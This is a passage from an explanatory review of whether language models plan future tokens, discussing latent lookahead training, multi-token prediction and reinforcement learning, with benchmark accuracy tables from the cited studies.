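Researchers also use multi-token prediction to speed up generation, by having models propose several tokens at once and then check them together. Noci and colleagues cite *Your LLM Knows the Future* (Samragh et al., 2025) as part of this work. Recovering several tokens this way from an ordinary model would support the claim that its hidden states contain information about them, much as the *Future Lens* experiments do. But any extra training may also teach the model to compute information it did not compute before.

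### Looking ahead before writing

Noci and colleagues train models to look several tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Their example is a Sudoku row in which the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell can hold only 3. Working out the later cell first leaves only 1 for the earlier one.

At a chosen position, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were the next token's vector. It repeats this several times, producing a series of hidden states before it writes a token. The model is trained so that the first state predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after, and so on. Each state can attend to all the others, including later ones, so the model can use them to revise the first state's prediction. It then writes a token based on the first state.

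Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on puzzles. Since extra positions might help on their own, they also tested "pause" tokens, which add the same number of positions but don't train them to predict later tokens. The table gives accuracy:

| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
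| ProsQA (finding connections in a graph) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gain on full-size Sudoku is large, and pause tokens did not improve results there. Greater depth doesn't explain the gain on small Sudoku, since an ordinary 32-layer transformer reached only 80%. The maze result is much weaker because the advantage over next-token training amounts to about six mazes in a test set of about 200, which could easily be due to chance.

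Noci and colleagues also tried multi-token prediction with extra heads on both sizes of Sudoku. Predicting a few extra tokens improved on next-token training, but predicting more brought no further gain, whereas latent lookahead kept improving. Latent lookahead also did worse when it wrote all the predicted tokens at once instead of only the first. So part of its benefit comes from training on later tokens, and part from using the predictions to reconsider the next one.

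The gains almost disappeared when they fine-tuned models that had already gone through ordinary pre-training. They tested OLMo 2, with one billion parameters, on three reasoning benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lookahead of 4 tokens | Lookahead of 6 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 38.0% | 39.0% | 37.9% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.0% | 23.0% | 26.8% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 18.2% | 18.7% | 18.3% |

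These results come from one training run per setting, and neither setting helped on all three. On a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters, the best result on GSM8K was 47.0%, against 46.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and performance on Sudoku didn't improve.

Noci and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may already have learned to look ahead, which would leave less for the new method to add. The Sudoku result doesn't fit this explanation well, because the Qwen model solved few puzzles with either method and had plenty of room to improve. Fine-tuning may be too short to teach this skill, or the pre-trained model's way of computing may be too hard to change. Pause tokens also help much more when developers include them from the start of training. Pre-training a language model with latent lookahead would be a better test, but each training step requires several sequential passes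 through the model.

A change of objective may not be needed to improve predictions of ordinary text. Monea and colleagues kept the next-token loss but trained models with separate positions for prediction and storage. Their largest such model averaged 66.3% accuracy on five standard benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for an ordinary transformer and 64.8% for the control without the separation. These figures also come from single runs, but the models were pre-trained on text, a setting where latent lookahead has yet to show a clear benefit.

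### Models trained on more than the next token

Many current models are not trained on next-token prediction alone. Noci and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in 2024, with a form of multi-token prediction. Extra modules make each later prediction using the final hidden states from the one before, and the developers can discard these modules afterwards. Finding later tokens in such a model's hidden states with a probe would be weak evidence about next-token training, because the model was trained to predict those tokens directly.

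Reinforcement learning can reward a model for steering its own text, which teacher forcing can't do. The model continues from its own words and receives a reward for the result, so training can favour an early word because of the text it leads to. This could produce planning that next-token prediction would not have, and many models that write out their reasoning have been trained with reinforcement learning.

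Reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily solve the path-star task, however. A model that can already follow an arm gets its reward exactly when its first node is right, so if it has to answer immediately, the reward gives it no more information than the loss on the first node did. Writing out its reasoning would help much more. It could write 7, then 2, then 8, each with a single look-up, and then give the path in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan also suggest training on written reasoning to avoid the failure. This may not be enough for larger problems, since Frydenlund cites work by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which transformers still struggled as graphs grew, even when they wrote out their search.

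Solving such a problem after writing out the steps doesn't show that a model can look ahead in its hidden states, because the later tokens are by then in the text it reads. A finished assistant's success also doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Comparing the assistant with its base model helps, as it did in the Qwen-3 experiments on articles and verbs. But a base model is a clean test of next-token training only if its developers disclose that they pre-trained it on the next token alone.
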